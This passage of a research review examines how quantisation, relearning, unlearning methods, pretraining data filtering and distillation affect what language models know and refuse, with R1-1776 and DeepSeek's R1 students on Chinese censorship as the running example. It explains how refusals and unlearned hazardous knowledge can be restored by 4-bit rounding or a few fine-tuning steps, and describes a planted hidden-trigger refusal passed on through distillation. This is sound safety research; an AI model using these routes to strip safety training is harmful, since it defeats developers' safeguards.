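The closest test of the first explanation uses a different model and a harmless behaviour. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The lists never mentioned pandas, yet the fine-tuned model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for control models. Quantising the model to 8 bits hardly changed this rate. At 4 bits, one rounding method raised it to 61–67% and another lowered it to 28–30%, although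 the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

Masud and Shefa then measured how much of the fine-tuning had survived. If d is the list of weight changes before rounding and d_Q the list afterwards, the surviving share is

(d_Q · d) / (d · d)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The share was above 99% for both methods, so rounding had not undone the fine-tuning even where most of the preference had disappeared. When the researchers shuffled one method's errors among neighbouring weights without changing their sizes, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered more than their size.

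Models trained on text that openly expressed the preference were about five times less sensitive to the choice of method. Perplexity's training was open in this sense, which makes R1-1776's return to censorship harder to explain. But the openly trained models also received far less training, so the difference may come from the size of the weight changes.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Unlearning gives a clearer test, because researchers know exactly what they trained the model to forget. Zhang and colleagues used several unlearning methods to make one model forget BBC news articles it had been trained on and another forget the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also tried to protect other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the material at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

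The table gives scores for questions about the news articles. They measure how closely the wording of each answer matches the correct one.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Never trained on the articles | 33.1 | Not reported | 36.0 |
| Unlearned (average of four methods) | 34.7 | 34.3 | 51.5 |

At full precision, the unlearned models looked much like the one that had never seen the articles, but at 4 bits they came close to the original. Rounding adds no information about the news, and the model without the articles improved by only three points, so the unlearned models must have already had most of the knowledge. AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce errors, produced almost the same recovery as simple rounding.

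Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small weight changes that unlearning makes. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging other knowledge. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, peaks at 0.00001 or less in common unlearning tests, compared with 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama-3-8B. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise argues that if a change is smaller than half a rounding step, the old and new weights will often round to the same value.

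In Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, the emphasis is on how fragile the forgetting is. If L is the loss that unlearning minimises, W the unlearned weights and E the rounding error, then approximately

L(W + E) ≈ L(W) + g·E + ½ EᵀHE

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. When the curvature is high, even a small error can raise the loss sharply and undo the forgetting. Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around an unlearned model and found that the one for the forgotten material curved much more steeply than the one for the retained material. On this account, rounding only has to disturb the weight changes, without cancelling them.

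Wang and colleagues report that knowledge of the news articles rose from about 13% to 54% after 4-bit rounding. This does not independently confirm the 2024 study, because their baseline scores are identical to the ones in that study. Their percentages differ from the 2024 ones partly because they compare the rounded models with the original model at full precision.

Later experiments have not always found that quantisation recovers forgotten knowledge. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) used the same news and book tests. After ordinary unlearning that protected other knowledge, 4-bit rounding lowered the score for forgotten knowledge in seven of eight cases and raised it by one point in the other. The news models had forgotten little before rounding, but on the books two methods had eliminated word-for-word recall, and it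 stayed at zero after rounding. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), 4-bit rounding also restored nothing to an unlearned Yi-6B model. The paper still classes that model's forgetting as reversible, so a failure to recover knowledge by rounding does not show that the knowledge is gone.

The result also depends on which weights are rounded. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested unlearning that took the form of a LoRA add-on to Llama-3-8B. Simulated 4-bit rounding of the add-on raised accuracy on forgotten facts from 2.8% to 26.2% for one method and from 0.8% to 15.1% for another. When the researchers merged the add-on into the model and used a common 4-bit format, the knowledge did not return. The paper describes 8-bit rounding as harmless, but its 8-bit scores were zero even for methods that had failed to unlearn anything, so the simulated 8-bit rounding may have broken the model.

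Most attempted fixes make the unlearning changes larger, concentrate them in fewer places, or train the model to forget under simulated rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that concentrating larger changes in selected layers carries more of the weights across a rounding boundary. The cost is often damage to other knowledge:

- Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. For one method, the score for forgotten book knowledge at 4 bits fell from 33.7 to 4.8, but the full-precision score on general-knowledge questions fell from 6.7 to zero.
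- Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights and changed only selected layers. In one case, the score for forgotten news at 4 bits fell from 53.7 to 29.3, and the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 48.8 to 31.6.
- Khan and Sohel trained the model to forget at both full and 4-bit precision. Accuracy on the forgotten facts stayed below 5%, but so did accuracy on the retained ones.

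Abitante and colleagues had better results with LoRA in one case, where forgotten book knowledge stayed at or near zero after 4-bit rounding and the score for retained knowledge was 50.3, against 44.1 without LoRA. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for forgotten news by 9.4 points, to 28.8, and lowered the score for forgotten books.

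### Refusal rates in ordinary chat models

Most compressed models have not been through unlearning or retraining to remove censorship. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests across six models and several formats. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, uses the first six formats below, and the number in each name is roughly the bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit.

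| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

An AI model judged these replies. On a second measure of refusal, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 68 points after GPTQ quantisation, even though its text quality score rose. A developer who checked only text quality would have approved the quantised model. In every AWQ and GPTQ version examined, the refusal direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97, so an intact refusal direction does not guarantee that a model will refuse.

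Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found smaller changes, in both directions. On 400 prompts written to get round refusals, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0% before quantisation. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on these prompts. But when Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to harmful requests, its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either test.

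To find out whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya built versions with altered rounding errors:

altered weights = original weights + a × rounding error

Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and −1 reverses every error. Larger values of a produced larger changes in behaviour, and reversing the errors tended to reverse the direction of the change. Shuffled or random errors of the same size changed compliance by about one point or less on average. The direction of each change therefore came from the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

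The effect on refusals is hard to predict even when the quantisation method is known. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by about 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ on the same model. They used different prompts and software, either of which could explain the difference.

Quantisation can greatly change how often an individual model refuses harmless requests, even when the average across models barely changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average refusal rate for these requests was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No change at 8 bits was significant.

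In Kaya's test with supplied openings, 8-bit rounding left the overall rates about the same but changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. If the original model answers a single request and the compressed copy refuses it, that is therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour. R1-1776's refusal of ten whole clusters of topics is much harder to attribute to this instability.

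Below 4 bits, a falling refusal rate can also mean that the model has stopped working. At 2 bits, Masud and Shefa's Qwen model could no longer produce a valid one-word answer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested quantisation of the numbers a model keeps in temporary memory while it writes, rather than of its weights. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests at full precision, 73.1% at 4 bits and 71.6% at 3 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% at full precision to 76.6% at 3 bits, then fell to 34.7% at 2 bits.

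### Factual accuracy at lower precision

In the unlearning studies, rounding also lowered models' scores on facts that nobody tried to remove. Before any unlearning, Zhang and colleagues' news model was tested on the articles it was meant to keep, and scored 55.2 without rounding, 54.1 at 8 bits and 48.2 at 4 bits. Their book model fell from 66.9 to 65.7 and then 50.5. Abitante and colleagues found similar drops at 4 bits, of about a tenth on news and a quarter on books. Their book model also lost five points at 8 bits. These studies used simple rounding, and more careful methods may preserve more knowledge.

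Quantisation seems to harm reasoning less. Neural Magic (2025) released compressed copies of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, the example file's family, and reported how much of the originals' accuracy they kept. The 8-bit copies kept nearly all of it, except for the smallest model, which kept 97%. At 4 bits, models with 7 billion weights or more kept at least 97%, and the smallest kept about 94%. The tests measured reasoning, so they don't show how well the copies recall rare facts.

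*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) helps explain why so much survives quantisation. In a trained model, the error added at each stage tends to partly cancel the error from earlier stages, whereas errors build up much more in a model with random weights. The remaining error mainly rotates the final hidden state, which has relatively little effect on the scores of the most likely next words. Rounding can therefore leave a well-established answer intact but may still change a close choice between refusing and answering.

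### Which behaviour was trained last

Later training usually changes a model's weights much less than pretraining did. Rounding the weights is most likely to disrupt the smallest and least robust changes, which often come from the last stage of training. The model then tends to return to its earlier behaviour. Quantisation therefore brought back the refusals that R1-1776 had been trained to drop and the knowledge that the unlearned models had been trained to forget. By the same reasoning, an ordinary chat model, which learned to refuse after it learned the facts, should refuse less once it is quantised.

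The large losses of refusal with AWQ and GPTQ fit that prediction, but the 4-bit Llama that complied less often and the rounding method that strengthened the preference for pandas do not. Rounding errors have their own pattern, which can strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The order of training is therefore most useful as a guide when the last stage made small changes and the model still had a strong competing behaviour from earlier training.

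DeepSeek's fine-tuning was the last stage of training for the 8-bit file in the opening example, and it is the likely source of any refusal about 1989. Rounding would therefore be more likely to weaken the refusal than to create it. But most such models show no significant change either way at 8 bits, and if the 16-bit version could give an account of 1989, the 8-bit file probably still contains it.

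## Models that have had knowledge removed or never learned it

Researchers need to know how a model behaves without a piece of knowledge before they can tell whether a model that refuses to share it still has it. They can try to remove the knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning, or prevent the model from learning it in the first place. Unlearning takes far less compute because it doesn't require repeating the pretraining. But rounding a model's weights to 4 bits has brought back news articles that unlearning had supposedly removed, so an unlearned model may still contain the knowledge.

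### How unlearning works

An unlearning method starts from a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. Most methods take one of three approaches to the forget set:

- Some raise the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and gradient ascent does the reverse. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that pushes less hard as the unwanted text becomes less likely.
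- Some scramble internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states at chosen layers towards a random direction when the model processes text on the unwanted subject.
- Others train the model to give a fixed reply, such as "No idea".

Gradient ascent on its own tends to wreck the whole model. Gradient difference therefore trains normally on the retain set at the same time, using the combined loss

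L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets.

A model trained to forget something can behave quite differently from one that never learned it. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, then asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly chose L. After RMU, the model repeated the word "Answer", and after NPO it chose C. Not knowing about the disaster wouldn't prevent a model from answering a question about spelling, so these models had apparently learned to malfunction when they saw the word.

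A model trained to give a fixed refusal may still pick the right answer from a list, as Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, a study of models that handle images as well as text. They aim for "honest ignorance", in which the model has lost the knowledge and says so.

A model that doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as guessing. Chen and colleagues' method cut a small Qwen model's accuracy from 49.17% to 1.67% on questions about invented people it had learned about, far below what guessing would give on any ordinary test. Unless the model was declining to choose, it had probably learned to avoid the right answers, which would require keeping some trace of them. The researchers warn that pushing the right answer to the bottom of the ranking creates "anti-knowledge" that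 someone could reverse.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test in which Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some forgotten facts and ask it about others avoids the problem of misleading replies. In 2024 they applied it mainly to Llama-3-8B, using gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Besides the dates of twentieth-century events, the facts covered academic knowledge and hazardous subjects. The researchers retrained each model on 628 questions, tested it on another 157, and calculated

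recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

with both accuracies measured on the 157 test questions. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

Complete removal would not bring this rate to zero, because the questions have four options and guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that had lost all the knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 42%, far below 88%.

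The comparison is fair because both models receive the same retraining, so practice with the question format helps both. The retraining facts must also not reveal the test facts, which Deeb and Roger checked with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had not previously been trained on the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after retraining on the others, only a little above chance. They had no equivalent model for the real-world facts, where some leakage between questions is harder to rule out.

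Making the unlearning stronger did little more to remove the dates. When the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. The model could no longer use much of its knowledge, but most of the dates were still stored in it.

The birthdays were also an exception. Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then applied the unlearning methods. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. The original model can't have scored above 100%, so these two models got at most 35% of the test birthdays right, close to the 31.2% scored by the model that never knew them. Unlearning may therefore remove facts that a model learned briefly and late, even when it only hides facts from pretraining. For this reason,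 tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them can overstate how well unlearning works.

Retraining might also miss knowledge that a model hides fact by fact. To test this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others, changing only layers that did not store the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Deeb and Roger caution that a model could still hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some would not reveal the others.

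In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer methods. Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on computer security questions before unlearning. RMU cut this to 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. The best of the new methods cut it to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

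Xiao and colleagues traced the difference to the directions along which hidden states change. Hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the few large directions, which many facts have in common, so retraining on some facts reverses the change for all of them. In a simplified mathematical model of the network, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is approximately

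1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. The reversal is fast where the variance is large and very slow where it is small. The new method therefore concentrates its changes in the small directions. This makes them harder to undo, whether or not the information is gone.

### What hidden states show after unlearning

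Linear probes can find a forgotten skill without retraining the model. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned models on random answers to make them forget tasks. The models' replies to those training examples became close to random, but linear probes on their hidden states could still do the tasks reliably.

The forgetting also spread unpredictably. According to Zhang's 2025 thesis of the same title, models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but began answering randomly when asked whether one sentence follows from another. The thesis tested skills rather than stored facts, so its result is less direct evidence about facts than Deeb and Roger's.

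Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a general sign of ignorance in the hidden states. They paired each question q with a version a that left out the identifying names, and calculated

Δv = h(q) − h(a)

where h is the average hidden state over the question's words at one layer. The subtraction cancels the wording that the two versions have in common. If the model knows the subject, the remaining differences should point in similar directions from one question to the next. If it doesn't, they should scatter.

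In all ten models tested, the differences were more scattered for questions about invented authors than for questions about Harry Potter. No model could have known about the invented authors, so those questions tested true ignorance. Some of the extra scatter could be because those questions cover several unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world.

The researchers then used five methods to make three models forget Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. The scatter measures distinguished RMU from methods that work mainly on a model's outputs, even when the replies seemed to show equal forgetting. Models with more scatter tended to recover less of the knowledge when the researchers put examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. For other recovery methods, different measures worked best, and the correlation was sometimes reversed.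 RMU scrambles hidden states by design, so scatter in an RMU model may reflect the scrambling and be a poor guide to what knowledge the weights hold.

### The case for newer methods

Defenders of unlearning reply that these results are evidence against particular methods, not against unlearning itself. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original answers elsewhere.

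On the face of it this is just another kind of refusal training. The main novelty is the loss, which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Let q be the probability that the model already gives to the next word of the refusal. The standard loss, based on the KL divergence, then pushes on the model's output scores with a strength of 2(1 − q), while JensUn's loss pushes with a strength of

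q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

When q is 0.01, as it might be at the start of training, the first is 1.98 and the second is about 0.05. JensUn therefore avoids the large early changes that damage the rest of the model, so training can continue for longer.

Singh and colleagues tested unlearning with 100 questions on five lesser-known historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every rewording of the question, both with and without unrelated questions and answers placed before it. A small Llama model could recall 76% of the facts before unlearning and none afterwards. Its accuracy on questions about knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 60.1% to 56.0%.

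The researchers next fine-tuned the unlearned models on either unrelated material or the retained questions. The table gives the percentage of forgotten facts that each model knew after 400 steps of unlearning.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated material | After retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
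| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After only 200 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the retained questions brought JensUn's figure back up to 23%, so the longer training matters.

In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, the researchers retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on those from the other three. It answered 5% of these correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another test, they trained a model to forget the Salem witch trials, then retrained it on up to ten of the 20 questions about them. This recovered at most one of the other answers. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not restore the knowledge either.

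This is much better than the older methods, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Two topics provide only about 40 different facts for retraining, compared with Deeb and Roger's 628 questions. The rise from 5% to 15% could mean that more was left to recover, though with so many rewordings, some of the rise may be luck. The comparison did not include a model that had never learned the five topics, which would have provided a baseline.

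Members of the same group later used harder questions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They wrote 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster and asked for each in several ways. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and an indirect one refers only to the disaster of January 1986. With training data of the earlier kind, an RMU model revealed 4% of the facts when asked only direct questions and 100% when the researchers added the other types. For JensUn, the figures were 0% and 12%. When the training data also covered reverse questions, JensUn's 12% fell to 0% and RMU's figure stayed at 100%.

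Reverse questions contain most of the fact, so a model could name the right shuttle without knowing the number of seconds. But RMU did badly on indirect questions too, and revealed 80% of the facts when the researchers combined indirect and direct questions. JensUn sometimes started with "No" or "No idea" and then wrote nonsense. The researchers' improved version, JensUn++, gives fluent replies such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." A user could easily mistake that for an ordinary knowledge refusal.

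Other recent methods also resist retraining better than NPO. In *RepSelect* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B assigned correct answers to biology questions an average probability of 16.8% before unlearning. After unlearning and retraining, this was 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with the paper's own method. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that, throughout retraining, a model unlearned with a version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole stayed close to a reference model trained only on the retained data.

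Studies disagree about which older methods best resist retraining. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that gradient difference and NPO were generally more resistant to retraining on the forgotten subject than RMU or methods that train a model to decline. Singh and colleagues found RMU far more resistant than gradient difference, but they retrained on different material. That may explain the conflict, since a method that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another.

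### Building removal into the model

The clearest comparison is with a model that never saw the material. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained models with one billion weights on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and another of the same size on the web text alone. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make an ordinary model forget the books, then fine-tuned it on part of the books. The fine-tuning undid the unlearning within ten steps, as shown by a sharp improvement in the model's predictions of the remaining text.

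One kind of model is designed from the start so that developers can remove knowledge later. Some of its components, called the backbone, are active for every document. Each source of text also activates its own small selection from a separate pool of components, called sinks. Details found in only one source tend to end up in its sinks, because training on other documents changes those less often. To make the model forget a source, the developer switches off that source's sinks. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them.

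The researchers also trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles, giving each article its own sinks, and compared it with models trained without certain articles. Switching off an article's sinks removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article. But the models trained without the article could still predict some of those facts, apparently by inferring them from related articles. The sinks have to be part of pretraining, so the method can't be used on existing models. The researchers tested it only on models with one billion weights and no post-training.

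### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Filtering the training data comes closest to producing a model that truly lacks the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with certain biology documents removed. They tested the models on biology questions chosen as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

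The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the milder version, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

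The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete a statement without seeing any options. They scored somewhat higher on multiple-choice questions, possibly because they had learned general tricks for choosing between options. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles hidden states when a dangerous subject comes up.

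Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to the missing biology quickly undid circuit breaking. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had kept out the facts but left the ability to read and reason about them, so it offers little protection if a model can search the web. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning undid that too.

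Filtering seems to suit precise facts better than general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from pretraining data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, perhaps because writing toxic text takes no special knowledge. The biology facts they filtered out came from a small share of documents. The 1989 protests are also a matter of fact, but accounts of them appear in many news reports, histories and biographies, so a filter would have much more to catch.

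These models had no post-training as assistants, so the study doesn't show whether a filtered chatbot would guess or decline.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless test subject and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. They removed the documents that a classifier ranked highest for medical content, amounting to 20% of the text. They then used the most medical of the removed documents for gradient ascent, taking one such step after every 50 steps of ordinary training.

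They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained without filtering. The largest model with filtering alone needed about 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised this to 0.15 million, and removing medical content word by word raised it to 0.23 million. Suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, 20.36 times as much as filtering alone. For the smallest model the ratio was 3.05, so the advantage grew with model size. General ability declined only slightly.

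A filtered model is already close to one that never learned the subject, so if suppression only removed knowledge, the suppressed model should relearn at about the same speed. Because the suppressed model needed 20 times as much text, suppression must also have made the subject harder to learn. The relearning test therefore can't measure how much knowledge a suppressed model lacks, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether theirs holds less medical knowledge or just organises it differently.

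Every model eventually caught up, and the absolute amounts of data were small: 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.010% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seem far more resistant, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, while answering biology questions takes specific facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after a longer round of fine-tuning.

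### Four kinds of model compared

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an earlier study that found unlearning no more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mostly obscure knowledge. This finding fits the older methods in the table below better than it fits JensUn. The studies used different models, subjects and measures, so only large differences between the rows are informative.

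| Treatment | Behaviour when asked | Effort to restore answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Declines, usually in stock phrases | Ten fine-tuning examples ended the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Unlearning, older methods | Gives wrong answers or nonsense | Ten steps reversed NPO, according to Ghosal and colleagues |
| Unlearning, JensUn | Says "No idea", sometimes followed by nonsense | 1,000 steps on two topics brought back 15% of the facts on three others, according to Singh and colleagues |
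| Data filtering | Does no better than chance without a list of options, but can use information in the prompt | O’Brien and colleagues report resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.10 million tokens to restore predictions of medical text |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | Predicts text and answers on the subject poorly | Glarou and Jaggi needed 2.09 million tokens to restore predictions of medical text |

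## Whether a student model inherits its teacher's refusals

A model can also learn to refuse from another model, because distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, including any refusals. If the outputs contain no refusals, the student may keep the habits it already had. It can be hard to tell whether a student learned its habits from the teacher or already had them, as with the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

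### What the student learns from

Most distillation of language models uses text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, the developer discards the poor answers, and the student trains on the rest. The training data includes a refusal only if one of the prompts provoked it and the developer kept it. A dataset of solutions to mathematics problems may contain no refusals.

A student can also learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text the teacher writes, because a teacher that answers a question may still assign some probability to refusing it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. A common version trains the student to reduce the KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's at each position.

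*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches using teachers with a planted habit of refusing prompts that contained a hidden trigger. The teachers refused almost all such prompts. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. Political censorship is similarly conditional, appearing only when a sensitive topic comes up, so text about other subjects may give a student few chances to learn it.

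### R1's six students

Naseh and colleagues collected their 10,030 prompts using 96 categories of sensitive subjects, which they drew up with the help of an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet. About 90% of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, and an OpenAI model wrote the rest. The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on the set is 100%.

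A second set, with 30 new questions in each category, better shows how widely R1 censors. It censored all 30 questions in 66 of the 96 categories. The lowest rate was 66.7%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. When the researchers translated the main set, R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. But they saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. If a student were trained on such summaries, its training data would therefore include R1's discussion of sensitive subjects but no refusals.

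The researchers then gave the 10,030 prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They counted stock replies and refusals, both those given without reasoning, which is how R1 itself censors, and those given after some reasoning.

| Student | Censored without reasoning (%) | Censored after reasoning (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
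| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

By this count, the students inherited almost none of R1's censorship. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student from the opening example censored its replies to about 25 of the 10,030 prompts. However, most of the replies that the students censored after reasoning concerned Tiananmen Square, so that model is more likely to refuse a question about 1989 than one about any other subject.

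The wording of these refusals suggests that they came from R1. In one case, a student began its reasoning by identifying itself as DeepSeek-R1, then gave the same apology that R1 gives. A model built by Meta or Alibaba would have been unlikely to write this before DeepSeek trained it. Naseh and colleagues think it is plausible that DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples included some censored replies, but they did not investigate further.

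DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chat model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the prompts, far fewer than R1. Most of its outright refusals were again about Tiananmen Square.

### How few examples it takes

The low rates in R1's students could mean that distillation is bad at passing on censorship, or that DeepSeek's samples contained very little of it. To find out which, Naseh and colleagues ran a small distillation. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples from an earlier project, plus a few prompts about Taiwan with R1's censored replies. They then tested the model on 200 other prompts about Taiwan.

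With ten added examples, the student censored 82% of the test prompts, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the researchers replaced the stock replies in ten examples with the same refusal, the rate was 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. Adding 30 examples changed the student's scores on reasoning tests only a little, from 84.6% to 81.2% on a set of mathematics problems and from 41.9% to 43.4% on a set of difficult science questions.

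The student also began to censor prompts from ten other political categories, though less often than prompts about Taiwan. On ordinary science questions, it more often skipped its reasoning and went straight to an answer, which might still be correct. It had apparently learned both R1's censorship and its habit of skipping reasoning.

Distillation can therefore pass on censorship with very few examples. Ten examples made up about 1% of the training set, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be 8,000. The students' low rates suggest that the real share was much smaller. The comparison is rough, though, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already a post-trained Chinese model and may have needed few examples to learn censorship, while five of DeepSeek's six students started from base models.

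### Why measurements of the same student disagree

Perplexity's result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama student was very different from Naseh and colleagues' figure of 0.15%. Perplexity's model card lists a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 for the student before the company retrained it and 0.2 afterwards. Perplexity's figure for R1 itself was about 85%, so by this measure the student had inherited nearly all of its teacher's censorship.

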